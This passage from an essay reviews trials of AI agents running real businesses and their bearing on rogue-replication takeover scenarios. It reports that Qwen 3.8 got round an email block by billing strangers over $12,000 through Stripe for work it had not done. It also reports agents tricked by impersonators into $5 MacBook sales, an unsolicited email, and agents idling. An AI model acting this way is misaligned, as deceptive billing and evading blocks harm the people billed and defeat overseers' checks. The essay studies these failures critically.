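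An earlier trial by a startup had fewer rules and worse results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Most of them slept for more than half of that time, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping can be reasonable while an agent waits for customers, but these agents had none, so they had in effect stopped pursuing their goal.

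Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe. It billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. This was coherent behaviour in a narrow sense, since Qwen found another way to pursue the same goal. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone would have paid.

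Among the takeover scenarios, these results matter most for rogue replication, in which agents must earn the money for their own computing power. Late-2026 models can't yet do this by honest trade over three days, even when a company provides the bank account. The evidence is weaker for agents willing to steal, because Andon Labs' rules exclude the methods they would use.

### What real customers add to a simulation

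Agents that run real businesses face interruptions that no experimenter planned. The refund crisis began because the people who handled refunds were busy, which doesn't happen in the simulated businesses. A real business also brings the agent back to the same people repeatedly, which puts it at a disadvantage if it forgets promises from last month that they remember. Mona's baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. Anthropic's employees learned how Claudius responded to pressure, and they tried other tricks when they got bored with discounts.

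Mistakes made outside a simulation also last, and deleting an agent's notes does not undo them. In December 2025, an agent in the AI Village that was trying to perform random acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious.

People often kept the agents' worst mistakes from becoming irreversible. Customers once impersonated an Andon Labs employee on Slack and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a human had to approve the purchase and no order went out. The agents' record is therefore weak evidence of how often they would make fatal errors if nobody checked their work.

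None of these reports gives a full count of how often people stepped in, which makes it much harder to estimate how well agents recover on their own. An agent might go off track ten times in a month and return to useful work every time. If staff corrected it eight of those times, its own recovery rate was 20 per cent, but an outsider who saw only that the shop stayed open might think it was 100 per cent.

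There is no second café with a human manager to compare with the Stockholm café, although Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes it as a "controlled experiment". Each of these businesses has run only once. Luna and Mona also use different models in different trades and countries, so comparing them can't show which model is more coherent.

The people who tell these stories also have their own interests. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and Andon Labs has begun to offer outsiders Pion, the platform on which its agents run their businesses. Both companies have been open about embarrassing failures, but those failures also made the projects famous. Journalists are more independent, but a striking failure, such as the exploding eggs, makes a better story than a routine success, such as an agent remembering to follow up on a permit application. A complete log of one ordinary month at the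 café, with every human correction marked, would be more useful than another collection of anecdotes.
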